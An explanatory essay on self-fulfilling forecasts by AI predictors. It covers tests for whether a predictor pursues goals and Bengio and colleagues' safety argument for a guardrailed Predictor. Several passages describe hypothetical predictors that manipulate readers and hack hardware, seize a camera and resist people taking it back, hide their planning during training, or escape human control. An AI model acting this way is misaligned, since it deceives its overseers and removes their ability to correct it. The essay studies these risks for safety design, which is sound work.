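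A false hypothesis can survive this process. Suppose a founder gives most of her weight to the true curve, but some to a gloomy hypothesis on which her chance of success is always halfway between her belief and 0.1. If the gloomy hypothesis has even 2 per cent of the weight, the blended curve no longer touches the diagonal near 0.8 or 0.9, and 0.1 is the only self-fulfilling belief left. At 0.1 both hypotheses give her the same chance, so no result can shift weight to the true one, and she keeps expecting to fail.

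Demski compares this with a weakness in futarchy, a proposal to choose policies through betting markets. Someone who dislikes a policy can bet heavily that it would be a disaster. If the bets prevent its adoption, the organizers refund them, so nobody tests the claim. Caspar Oesterheld has devised a remedy for such markets, but Demski had no proposal for adding it to the theory.

Stable beliefs seem easier to learn. A belief is stable if nearby beliefs move towards it when the agent revises them. The table gives invented figures for two ways of wiring the motor.

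| Robot's belief that the motor will run | How often it runs with steep wiring | How often it runs with flat wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The self-consistent beliefs are 0, 0.5 and 1 in both cases. With steep wiring, a robot that believes 0.6 sees the motor run 80 per cent of the time, so hypotheses that raise its belief gain weight, and it learns to turn the motor fully on. With flat wiring, a robot that believes 0.9 sees the motor run only 60 per cent of the time, so hypotheses that lower its belief towards 0.5 gain weight. It ends up with a motor that runs half the time, even though it could control the motor perfectly by being certain. If the motor matched the belief exactly, as Bob's jump does, experience would not push the robot's belief up or down.

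One could make the good belief stable by wiring the motor to run slightly more often than the robot believes it will whenever running is the better outcome. Demski finds this unsatisfying because the motor would need information about which outcome is better, and with that information it might as well make the decision itself.

Readers disagreed about how much the limit matters. One sketched how an agent could observe two switches, one it controls and one that behaves like a fair coin, and work out from their record which is which, provided it chose only among stable beliefs. Another thought an agent could also find the unstable beliefs, because if beliefs all around some region push outwards, there must be a self-consistent belief inside it. Demski answered that a hypothesis which holds the agent at an unstable belief gains no weight on average by doing so, and would eventually lose the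 weight it had through bad luck.

Whether a belief is stable depends only on how the world reacts to it, not on whether it is good for the agent.

### The honest news network

Demski illustrates the problem with a fictional broadcaster, Popular News Network, which reports expert forecasts of bank runs. The network knows its reports can cause or prevent runs. It follows two rules that match the theory's constraints. It reports as accurately as it can, and when several reports would be accurate, it chooses the one that leads to the fewest runs.

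Even so, the number of runs keeps rising. The network's analysts find about 5 per cent more runs each week than it forecast. Suppose it forecasts 20 runs and 21 happen. Honest reporters raise the next forecast to 21, and 22 happen. At this rate the number doubles in about 14 weeks. A forecast of no runs would be self-consistent but unstable, since a single unexpected run would start the climb again.

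The executives ask reporters to cut 10 per cent from every honest figure. If viewers believe the lower figures, a week with 20 runs leads to a forecast of 18 and then to about 19 runs, and runs halve in about 12 weeks. But viewers may notice that the published figures are no longer honest estimates. If they add 10 per cent back before reacting, runs grow by about 4 per cent a week, nearly as fast as before. Demski concludes that biased reporting would work in some cases and fail in many of the interesting ones.

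The reporters' part in this doesn't depend on the executives' wish for fewer runs. A network without the second rule would revise its forecasts in the same way, and runs would multiply just as fast. Its reporters would help cause them without preferring them, as the insomniac keeps himself awake without wanting to. One of Demski's readers suggested treating the states a system tends to move towards as its preferences, which would mean this network prefers bank runs. Demski was doubtful, and whether the suggestion is right depends on what it takes for a system to have a goal. The executives' preference is easier to recognize, because when the forecasts drifted towards more runs, they tried to prevent those runs by changing the forecasts.

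## Test whether the choice amounts to pursuing a goal

The suggestion of Demski's reader implies that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley prefers the bottom, which most people would not say. The definition of an optimizer used so far has the same weakness. It requires only that a process reliably bring about outcomes that rank high on some measure, so anyone who picks the measure after seeing the results can make every process pass. The first half of premise 5, that a capable system which systematically favours some outcomes is an optimizer, is therefore easy to grant in this sense. But granting it doesn't tell operators what they need to know, which is whether a tie-break is merely biased, like a worn die, or works towards a goal.

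### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process evaluates many candidates and keeps the best, like a program that tests thousands of wedding seating plans and prints the highest-scoring one. A control process gets a single attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to adjust its course as it flies. Each adjustment changes which courses are still possible, and the missile cannot try the others to compare them.

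Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program plays each game once, which is control, but it chooses each move by searching through many positions, which is selection. Demski adds that the program's model of the world limits how well such a search can do.

Engineers who build many versions of the founder's oracle and keep the one with the lowest loss are doing selection. The oracle would do the same internally if it worked out that 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 were all self-consistent and then compared them. Retraining doesn't compare options and is more like a thermostat, one of Demski's examples of control, which measures how far the room is from the target temperature and corrects the difference. Retraining corrects the gap between forecast and result, which is zero at both 0.1 and 0.9. It pursues a goal in the sense that a thermostat does, but the company's success or failure is a side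 effect.

In a comment on the dualist post, John_Maxwell described ordinary training as "Selection, not control", because the program searches for the settings that best fit a set of records. This describes training on old records well, but it fits less well once engineers retrain on the results of published forecasts, because each forecast then has consequences that nobody can take back, which Demski treats as typical of control.

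### How many bits a choice is worth

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a way to measure how strongly a process optimizes. Rank the possible outcomes by the process's preferences, then find the chance that an outcome at least as good would have occurred without the process. A chance of one half counts as one bit of optimization, and each further halving adds another bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a process that achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the chance is a quarter and the process has exerted two bits of optimization.

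Suppose that, as a baseline, the founder's oracle picks one of its three self-consistent forecasts at random, with equal chances. However the forecasts are ranked, it gives the best one a third of the time. An oracle that always gives the best one therefore exerts log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of optimization, the most possible with three forecasts and this baseline.

One can rank the company's results instead of the forecasts. Heitzig supposes that the startup would succeed 40 per cent of the time without a forecast, so a success counts for 1.3 bits. After a forecast of 0.9 it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so the forecast is worth 1.2 bits on average to someone who wants the company to succeed. If the oracle would otherwise have ended up forecasting 0.1, the same forecast is worth 3.0 bits.

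The answer depends heavily on the baseline, and a commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right one is the entire problem. The commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first counts for vastly more bits. A low count can be misleading too, because a choice between two self-fulfilling forecasts for a large bank counts for at most one bit against a fair coin but could decide whether the bank survives.

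### When many small choices add up

Suppose a company will come to dominate its market only if a predictor gives one particular combination of answers to twenty questions, favorable for its suppliers and unfavorable for its rivals. If each question has three self-consistent answers and the predictor picks among them at random, it will give that combination about once in 3.5 billion tries. A predictor that reliably gave it would have exerted about 32 bits of optimization. With a thousand such questions, the figure would be about 1,585 bits.

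If a predictor simply favored hopeful answers, its forecasts about suppliers would help the company, but its forecasts about rivals would stop the company from dominating. For the company to dominate, the predictor has to coordinate its choices towards that end.

A consistent bias can produce a result that looks like optimization when every question affects the same total. If a predictor gives 0.9 to a thousand founders like Heitzig's, about 900 of them succeed. Choosing at random between 0.1 and 0.9 would lead to about 500 successes, and the chance of getting 900 would be less than 1 in 10^160. But the rule "always give the hopeful forecast" fully explains the result. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a coin that always lands heads, where saying that the coin wants to land heads adds nothing to the explanation. Calling a system an optimizer is useful when we can predict where it will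 end up but not the steps it will take.

Yudkowsky also warns against picking a target after the event. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has less than one chance in a billion, so an observer could claim that a mind wanted whichever sequence came up. The remedy is to check whether the supposed goal shortens the description of what happened. If a goal takes 100 bits to describe and correctly predicts every choice among three equally plausible forecasts, each prediction saves about 1.6 bits. It takes 64 questions to save more than 100 bits, so one startup can't provide enough evidence.

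*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses a similar idea to define a statistical signature of aiming. Bengio and colleagues describe it as "reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behavior would reach only with vanishing probability", and compare it to finding a needle in a haystack. They argue that finding the needle reliably requires a signal of how close the search is, which their training withholds. They also argue that reaching a difficult and harmful goal would require many consistent misjudgements across many queries or users.

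A predictor can leave this signature even if all its forecasts are accurate. In an example from their paper, with numbers added here, a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. It moves up with whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. Suppose the predictor announces 3/4 when the counter is below 5, 1/4 when it is above 5, and 1/2 at 5. In the long run, the counter spends about 78 per cent of its time within one step of 5. If the predictor always announced 1/2, it would be equally well calibrated, but the counter would wander, and after 10,000 steps it would have about a 1.6 per cent chance of being that close.

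This weakens one part of the case for Bengio and colleagues' design. They argue that coordination would raise the predictor's loss, but that argument concerns predictions that depart from the honest answer. Coordinating among accurate forecasts doesn't raise the loss, so the protection has to come from elsewhere. In their design, it comes from having the surrounding scaffold choose among those forecasts.

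Bengio and colleagues also propose a symmetry that rules out the steering predictor. Nothing in the evidence distinguishes up from down, so swapping the two directions should only swap the predictor's answers. Its push at 3 must therefore be the reverse of its push at −3. A predictor that steers toward 5 violates this because it pushes upward at both. The symmetry still permits steering toward 0, which stays the same when the directions are swapped. Bengio and colleagues present the property as a specification for a predictor and its training, because it is hard to check from a finished system's answers. It is also harder to apply to success and failure, which are rarely as interchangeable as up and down.

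### Four tests for a goal

One test is whether the predictor favours the same kind of future across unrelated questions. The test needs questions with several known self-consistent answers, which in practice probably means using simulated readers. The tester names a measure in advance, such as growth or predictability, and counts how often the predictor brings about the future that ranks higher on it. If each question has two self-consistent answers, choosing by coin flip would produce the higher-ranking future on at least 15 of 20 questions only 2 per cent of the time. But someone who tried twenty unrelated measures on the same answers would have about a one in three chance of finding a result at least that strong by luck.

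The wording of the questions also matters. Heitzig distinguishes two meanings of "unbiased". A rule is agency-neutral if it leaves the system nothing to select, and value-symmetric if swapping the event for its opposite changes nothing. The rule "always give the lowest figure" is agency-neutral but not value-symmetric, so a tester should ask half of the questions about failure rather than success.

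One test is whether the predictor reaches the same outcome by other means when one is blocked. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why this matters with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not stop the water if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had changed.

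An operator can test the founder's oracle by forbidding some figures. Suppose engineers keep whichever version scores best, and the winner announces 0.975. If the operator then forbids figures above 0.9 and the engineers repeat the contest, the winner announces 0.021, because that forecast has a loss of 0.255, compared with 0.325 for 0.9. The founder's chance of success falls from 94 per cent to 6. The contest was selecting for predictability all along, and her success was one way to get it. A tie-break that favoured her success would have given 0.9 under the same ban. Retraining does not switch to another forecast to preserve either predictability or her success. If the operator forbids figures below 0.3, a forecast moving down towards 0.1 stops at 0.3, and the startup succeeds 22 per cent of the time.

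*Does it give up accuracy for the outcome?* Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the improvement in a predictor's loss into learning, which is fitting the world as it is, and steering, which is moving the world to where the loss is lower. The founder's oracle has a loss of 0.325 nats at its honest forecast of 0.9. If the investors did not react, announcing 0.975 would raise the loss to 0.392, so the oracle gives up 0.067 nats of accuracy. But the investors do react, which lowers the loss to 0.232, a gain of 0.160 from steering. *Performative Power* (2022) describes the same trade for a firm that minimizes its loss after users have reacted to its predictions, and so can push them towards more predictable behaviour.

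A positive result on this test is strong evidence of a goal, because a plain predictor has no reason to give up accuracy for anything else. A negative result is much weaker evidence against one, because the predictor that steered the counter gave up no accuracy, and neither would an oracle that chose only among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

*Does it coordinate across questions and time?* A tester could look for answers that together fit a distant outcome better than any simple lean would explain, as in the case of the suppliers and rivals. Bengio and colleagues require their Predictor to keep no memory between queries, which rules out strategies that depend on remembering earlier answers. But the predictor that steered the counter needed no memory, because it could work out which way to push from the counter's position. Hiding such information would be harder with startups and elections, since news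 reports would reveal how earlier forecasts had turned out.

The table applies the tests to five tie-breaks.

| Tie-break | Leans the same way across unrelated questions | Finds another route | Gives up accuracy for an outcome | Coordinates across questions and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | No | No | No | No |
| Retraining from a starting point | Only where starting points and readers are alike | No | No | No |
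| Simplicity | Probably, towards what was common before | No | No, though it can lose accuracy | No |
| Best score | Yes, towards predictable futures | Yes, if the search runs again | Yes, if it may give forecasts that are not self-consistent | Only if the score covers later questions |
| Explicit ranking of outcomes | Yes | Yes | Only if it may give forecasts that are not self-consistent | Only if the ranking covers several questions |

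Preferring simple forecasts can reduce accuracy. For example, a penalty on large values lowered a forecast share-price rise from 4 per cent to 1.3 per cent. But the predictor doesn't make that error to bring about a particular future, and if the operator forbade the simplest forecast, the next simplest might describe the opposite future. By contrast, if a predictor uses an explicit ranking that favours the founder's success and the operator forbids 0.9, it gives 0.8, the next best self-consistent forecast. If it may also give forecasts that are not self-consistent, it forecasts certain success, and she succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

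So the first half of premise 5 holds for a tie-break by best score or explicit ranking. It fails for a coin flip, and for retraining and simplicity it holds only if any steady bias counts as optimization. Even where it holds, the goals can be modest, since a tie-break that ranks the outcomes of one question at a time includes no plan for the rest of the world.

Demski drew similar distinctions when John_Maxwell offered a prize for an account of how a predictor could go wrong, by listing seven things that "going wrong" might mean. One was any tendency towards self-fulfilling forecasts, which retraining already has. Another was making such forecasts strategically to lower the loss on single questions, which corresponds to choosing the forecast with the best score. A third was accepting a worse loss now for a better one later, which would take coordination over time. Two others were manipulating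 the world towards any end and catastrophe by any means, the last of which need not involve a strategy.

All four tests rely on behaviour, and a capable system might behave differently when tested. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems improve, because a system with bad aims may find good behaviour useful. It also describes the evidence for deliberate scheming by current systems as limited and hard to interpret. Tests on a predictor that learned only from old records are easier to trust than tests on an agent that learned from rewards, because the rewards may have taught the agent to notice what its examiners want.

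### The predictor and its user as one optimizer

A predictor that fails every test for pursuing a goal may still be part of a larger system that optimizes. Demski suggested this about a machine and a man who often does what it predicts.

Suppose the man would go running on half of all days without a forecast. He follows forecasts with a sharpness of 5, as defined in the payment card model, and he is the only reader. If the machine starts at 0.55 and keeps correcting its forecast to match what he does, the forecast climbs to about 0.86, and he runs on 86 per cent of days. If the machine always forecast 0.5, or if he ignored it, he would still run on half of them. The man and the machine produce the new habit together, although neither was trying to create it. As long as that is true, the pair fails the test of finding another route, because neither would look for a treadmill if snow closed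 the path.

The result changes if the user has a preference. Suppose the founder's oracle breaks ties with a fair coin, so that it answers 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, and she decides which answer her investors see. She asks until she gets 0.9 and publishes that one. She has a seven in eight chance of getting it within three tries, and her company then succeeds nine times in ten. The founder is filtering the oracle's answers, and a filter that accepts some candidates and rejects others is Demski's simplest example of selection. The published forecasts always match what the people asking want, even though the oracle favors neither answer.

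An operator who tests only the predictor would miss this, but can catch it by also testing the published forecasts. If the published forecasts lean towards success and the unpublished ones do not, the preference comes from the users. If the predictor gave the same answer every time, the founder would have nothing to filter, although she could still try rewording the question.

### Accounts that would classify the cases differently

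Demski was replying to an essay by Evan Hubinger and others, who call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designers did the optimizing. By their definition, the version of the oracle that engineers kept because it announced 0.975 is also not an optimizer. An oracle that chose 0.975 by calculating its expected loss at every figure would be one. Both give the same answer, but if the operator forbids high figures, only the searching oracle switches to 0.021 without the engineers' help.

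Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In one of their examples, a thermostat is wired to a heater that has started to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, the fixed oracle that announces 0.975 is not an agent by itself, but the oracle and the engineers' contest together are.

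Retraining arguably qualifies too, because its forecasts would settle elsewhere if investors reacted differently. This is more generous than the table. However, retraining adapts only to keep forecasts and results in agreement, so under the definition its goal would be that agreement, not any particular outcome for the founder's company.

Alex Flint's account, which Kenton and colleagues quote, is broader still. Under it, anything is an optimizing system if one can rely on it to head for one of a few end states. Retraining together with its investors fits this well, since it ends at 0.1 from any starting point below 0.8. A ball in a valley also fits, and on this account Demski's reader was right about the news network and its bank runs. Kenton and colleagues object that the account doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which part is its environment, though that may be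 an advantage in the case of the man and his machine.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) sets a stricter standard, treating goals as mental representations that control behaviour and can combine with one another and with new knowledge. A person who wants to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury can form the goal of running it without getting injured, and can change her training when she learns that a shoe is bad for her knees. A line of code that always picks the self-consistent forecast with the highest chance of success controls the oracle's choice, but it can't adjust to news that the founder's product is dangerous. By this standard, even an explicit ranking of outcomes may not count as a goal.

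No precise definition of "goal" settles the question. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks mathematicians to define "goal" and "belief" in ways that would let people measure both in an AI system. Until such definitions exist, it recommends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and goals when that helps to predict it. It describes the stance as useful for AI agents but inappropriate for calculators. It cites the July 2026 attack on the website Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal that another AI agent had given them.

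For the founder's oracle, the stance is useful in some cases and adds nothing in others. The rule "it moves towards the last result" predicts a retrained oracle better than any goal would. But the stance helps with an oracle that jumps from 0.975 to 0.021 when the operator forbids high figures. Someone who had seen only its earlier forecasts would expect 0.9, while someone who thought of it as pursuing predictability would expect the jump.

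## Judge the danger from a superhuman predictor

The oracle that changes its forecast from 0.975 to 0.021 when its operator forbids high figures is pursuing predictability, but it can only affect whether one startup succeeds or fails. The second half of premise 5 is that such a goal becomes dangerous in a very capable predictor. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to think so. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that the right kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

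### Why a predictable world may be a bad one

Suppose a town asks a trusted predictor every evening which of its 1,000 shops will open the next day. On a normal day each shop opens with a probability of 0.8, whatever the others do, so even a perfect forecaster has an average loss of 0.50 nats per shop, or 500 for the town. But suppose a forecast of almost total closure would frighten people enough that each shop opened with a probability of only 0.01. That forecast would also be correct, and its average loss would be only 56 nats for the town, so a predictor that searched for the lowest loss would issue it and cause the shops to close.

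The loss doesn't measure whether anyone is better off. Hubinger and colleagues point out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Rubi and Johannes suggest in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence. The laboratory story describes one such future, in which a speech makes its listeners kill themselves. Langosco, in the post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, imagines a predictor that must forecast what a camera will record. It would get the best possible score by seizing the camera and feeding it a blank picture forever, and it would have a reason to stop people from taking the camera back.

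Predictable futures can also be good. A forecaster's expected loss is 0.008 nats for a sound bank that fails one year in a thousand, and 0.325 nats for a bank whose chance of failing has risen to 0.9 because of a gloomy forecast. A predictor seeking the lowest loss would choose the forecast that keeps the bank open. The danger comes from a powerful search over a vast number of futures, because the most predictable one may be one that nobody would want. The predictor would also need enough influence to bring that future about.

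The shop example assumes that the predictor compares the two losses. Retraining doesn't compare them. It might still lead to the closed town, but not because that town is easy to forecast.

A predictor that also took its later forecasts into account would have more ways to do harm. For example, Hubinger and colleagues note that it might try to influence how often people consult it. Rubi and Johannes think that a safe predictor very probably has to consider one forecast at a time, and that this may be nearly sufficient, depending on how dangerous the search for self-fulfilling forecasts is. But a reader of Langosco's post pointed out that even a single answer can be long, and if people read its beginning before the system finishes writing, the beginning can influence the events that the rest describes.

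### Why people's refusal may not be enough

People can refuse to carry out plans that a predictor forecasts will end badly. Hubinger and colleagues answer that this only restricts the predictor to futures that look good to its readers. A predictor seeking predictability would then look for predictable futures among those.

Suppose readers refuse almost every harmful future, but one future in a thousand is both harmful and attractive to them. The table gives the chance that a search comes across at least one such future.

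| Futures the predictor considers | Chance that at least one is harmful but looks good (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9 |

A predictor that found such a future would choose it only if it were also the most predictable of the futures that readers accept. But readers' refusal protects them less as the predictor's search gets stronger, unless their judgement improves as fast.

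Readers also judge a future by what the forecast shows them. Hubinger and colleagues describe an example from Paul Christiano and colleagues in which a system predicts what cameras will record. If people always took the action predicted to put the most happy faces on camera, they could end up in a world where people only look happy on camera. The forecast would be accurate because it covered only the recordings.

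People may also need to cooperate to keep a forecast from coming true, as with the shareholders who each do better by selling before the others. Rubi and Johannes point to real prediction markets on whether a named person will find a research partner or a romantic one. Possible partners may take a low price as a sign of some hidden flaw and stay away, though none of them wishes the person harm. Two governments that each expect a war and would rather strike first face the same problem as the shareholders, with far more at stake.

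These cases don't require the predictor to have a goal. A forecast that came from drift or a coin flip would affect the shareholders in the same way, so a well-designed training method wouldn't remove this danger.

### A planner that acts only once

In a post, Langosco asks whether engineers could accidentally create a system that searches for predictable futures, and calls such a system a consequentialist. It considers every means of achieving its objective, including manipulating its readers and hacking the computer it runs on, and chooses whichever works best.

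Engineers can train a predictor only on past data and never act on its answers during training, so that manipulation never improves its score. Langosco thinks this may not be enough, because a sufficiently general predictor would predict that its forecasts will influence events once people start to use it. It could then work out how to influence the world and do so without practice.

Langosco expects this because a capable predictor already makes choices. Thousands of times a second, it selects which inputs to attend to, which calculations to run first, and whether to keep thinking or answer. Training has shaped all of these choices to improve the forecast. If the system later becomes able to get more computing power by hacking its hardware, the natural way to extend what it has learned is to use that ability for better forecasts too. Langosco grants that a general predictor needn't generalize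 this way, and offers the conclusion as a default assumption for lack of better knowledge.

The doubtful assumption is that a predictor that learns to use calculations well will also learn to influence the world to its advantage. A chess program chooses which positions to examine, and making it stronger doesn't lead it to distract its opponent. But the program has no information about its opponent's nerves, whereas a predictor of human affairs has to model how people react to what they read. Its ordinary training would therefore give it the ability to manipulate them, though not obviously the inclination.

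### Does training remove the planner?

A commenter under the post objected that Langosco had assumed the box contained a perfect planner. Past data don't constrain what a system does after release, so a good score in training is no evidence for a planner in particular. Systems that predict well in training would all score the same, whether after release they crash, try to take over, or answer every question with a picture of a paperclip. Langosco replied that hard problems strongly favour general systems and that consequentialists are general.

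The commenter also argued that training would remove a planner before it became good at planning. An unskilled planner would sometimes mistake training for real use and bend a forecast to influence events. The bent forecast would be less accurate, so training would weaken the planning. Suppose the planner makes this mistake in 1 per cent of cases and loses 0.1 nats each time. Over a billion cases it loses a million nats, and it would have to be about 1.4 million bits shorter than a system that only predicts to make up for that loss. If it makes the mistake only once in a billion cases, it loses 0.1 nats in total, and training has practically nothing to correct.

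Langosco replied that a planner might never go through a clumsy stage. A weak system would just predict because it wouldn't know how to influence anything, and by the time it was strong enough to know how, it would also know that it should hide. The commenter agreed that the penalty would also encourage hiding, but thought it would be much easier for a system to learn not to plan than to learn both to plan and to hide it.

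A model may rarely confuse training with use, because its training records all come from the past. If a question concerns a date later than any in those records, the model can infer that people are now using it. Training would not penalize a habit that appeared only on such questions, but it would not teach the habit either, so the habit could arise only from the way the model generalizes.

The two also disagreed about which quantity training reduces. The commenter proposed the loss minus the lowest loss that any forecaster could have had on the same outcomes. For the founder's oracle, a forecast of 0.975 has a loss of 0.232, and the best forecast of the resulting outcomes, 0.944, would have had 0.217, a difference of 0.015. The difference is zero for the honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the outcome. It also gains nothing by making outcomes more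 predictable, because a correct forecast of 0.5 for the payment card also scores zero, despite its loss of 0.69.

Langosco pointed out that a predictor could also score zero by turning its own input into pure noise, since nobody could forecast noise any better. The commenter answered that training in small steps would never settle on this strategy. Input that is almost pure noise still contains a slight pattern, and each step rewards the predictor for forecasting that pattern, not for adding more noise.

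The commenter accepted that a predictor trained to reduce its loss by any means, including by influencing outcomes, would be the kind of agent Langosco feared. Training on past data doesn't push a predictor towards planning, as the commenter argued, but it also doesn't push it away from a plan to act only after release, as Langosco argued.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues want to remove every training signal that could reward influence. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the Scientist AI design, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training today's assistants to please people amounts to training them to care about the consequences of what they say. LawZero never trains its own Predictor to act in the world.

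Ordinary pre-training may also give a model human aims, because people's writing expresses their aims and the model learns to imitate that writing. Bengio and colleagues would therefore record most sentences as something that somebody said. "Shares will fall" would become a record that a certain newspaper claimed, on a certain date, that shares would fall. The Predictor would then have to explain why the newspaper made the claim, instead of continuing the text as the newspaper would.

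The central rule is that training must never reward a predictor for the consequences of its forecasts, whether actual or expected. This forbids both reinforcement learning on real outcomes and the engineers' contest between versions of the founder's oracle. The Predictor may still answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely the startup would be to succeed if the system announced 0.9. Such a question has only one correct answer, and the scaffold chooses which figure to announce.

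Rubi and Johannes would prefer a "consequence-blind" predictor, which ignores a forecast's effects when choosing it. For the founder, it might forecast 0.40, her chance without a forecast, which becomes wrong once investors read it. They consider such a predictor ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train one. Bengio and colleagues set a weaker requirement, under which their Predictor may foresee its effects as long as training never rewards it for them.

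They call the exact version of this rule consequence-invariance. It requires training to have the same symmetry that ruled out steering the counter towards 5. For instance, swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss leaves the past and all the probabilities unchanged, and gives each predictor a twin that treats heads exactly as the original treats tails. Training is consequence-invariant if the loss gives twins the same score and any change that training might make to one is as likely as the mirrored change to the other.

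A training method that rewards outcomes fails this test. Suppose the loss were lower for predictors whose forecasts led people to bring about heads. Such a predictor would then score better than an equally accurate twin whose forecasts led to tails.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal Predictor, which gives exactly the probabilities that its starting assumptions and the data imply, treats heads and tails alike. A real network won't, because its random starting weights already contain uneven errors, so Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariance only of the training process. A trained network can still lean towards heads or tails. Consequence-invariance would only make the two leans equally common across many training runs, provided the starting weights favoured neither. It also doesn't constrain a harm that is much less likely than its absence, because those two futures can't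 be swapped.

### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

The next step in the argument is to show that dangerous leans are rare. The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. The scaffold then applies a guardrail before it releases a forecast. It asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of the event compared with giving no answer, and withholds the forecast if the rise is too large. Suppose the bank in the example has a 0.1 chance of failing if the system gives no answer. Announcing 0.9 would multiply the odds of failure by 81, so a guardrail that counted bank failure as a harm would withhold that forecast.

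Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail on, using it raises the odds of the harmful event by more than a limit the designers have set. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss and prove that, at every stage of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any band, counted among networks with random starting weights. *C* is the largest factor by which training raises the share of dangerous predictors in any band. If *R* is one in a million and *C* is 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. The bound holds because the overall chance is an average over the bands, and the chance within each band is at most *C* × *R*.

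The theorem is easy to prove, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. To suggest that *R* is small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to pass a dangerous reply 100 times for each of them, which makes 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

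They also give a geometric version. Suppose a predictor's errors spread evenly, in random directions, over a billion possible questions, and the harm depends on 10,000 of them. The chance that even a thousandth of the total squared error falls on those 10,000 is below e^−1,800,000. The estimate fails if the harmful errors barely raise the loss, because errors then concentrate on those questions.

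These tiny numbers would be irrelevant if a single cause could produce all the errors. If one predictor in a million habitually underrates harms that build up slowly, that predictor makes all 10,000 errors. Langosco's planner would also make every error it needed, since they would all follow from one aim. Estimating *R* therefore means estimating how common planners are among systems that predict equally well, which is roughly what Langosco and the commenter disagreed about. On the idealized weighting by program length, a planner whose program is 20 bits longer than an honest predictor's would be about a million times rarer. If the two programs were equally long, planners would be as common as honest predictors.

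Bengio and colleagues reply that the harmful pattern is rare no matter what produces it, even if that is a planner hidden in the weights. They also require the system to explain its forecasts in plain statements and to assign each statement a probability. A planner would then have to either state its aims openly or keep up a consistent set of false probabilities, and the false probabilities would raise its loss. They concede that the weights might contain beliefs that the system can't put into words.

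They argue that *C* is small because training has no label showing which predictors are dangerous. Training can raise the share of dangerous predictors only if danger happens to correlate with something training responds to, such as the size of the corrections it makes. This argument seems reasonable for scattered errors, but nobody can yet calculate *C* or *R* for a real system.

### What the bound assumes and leaves out

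The guarantee also depends on the guardrail working when the Predictor is honest. Suppose the guardrail passes any forecast that raises the odds of disaster by up to 1 per cent. If a thousand 1 per cent rises compound, a one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the whole series of releases stays within the limit, and operators have to check this for each use.

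They also assume that giving no answer is the cautious choice, which is doubtful for a bank. Depositors who know that the system withholds alarming forecasts may treat silence as a warning and start the run that the guardrail was meant to prevent.

The theorem covers only harms that need many coordinated misjudgements or very large ones. It doesn't cover mistakes due to poor data, users who deliberately misuse a good predictor, agents that someone builds around it, or several predictors that respond to one another. It also measures safety by what the data imply, so the guardrail can let through a danger that the data don't reveal.

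The rule against learning from consequences applies within a single training run. Bengio and colleagues allow the results of earlier forecasts into the next run's data as ordinary records. Repeating this over several runs is a slow form of retraining, which doesn't reward the predictor for its influence but can still cause it to drift. They also forbid engineers to choose later predictors based on how earlier ones performed in use. A company would find that rule hard to follow, since customers tend to prefer the forecaster with the best record.

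### Which claims grow with capability

Several of the alarming claims become stronger as predictors improve. A more powerful search considers more futures, so it is more likely to find a harmful one that looks good. A predictor with a better record is trusted more, which can give it more self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from. A more capable planner would also confuse training with real use less often, so training would have less to correct.

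Greater capability also helps safety. Bengio and colleagues expect a Predictor with more computing power to come closer to the honest probabilities, which leaves less room for coordinated errors. Suppose the honest chance of harm is 0.2 on certain questions, and a predictor outputs 0.01 so that the guardrail will pass them. Each such answer raises its expected loss by 0.43 nats. If these questions make up 1 per cent of training, its overall loss rises by 0.0043 nats. Training that brings a predictor within 0.001 nats of the ideal loss would rule out this error on more than about a quarter of these questions.

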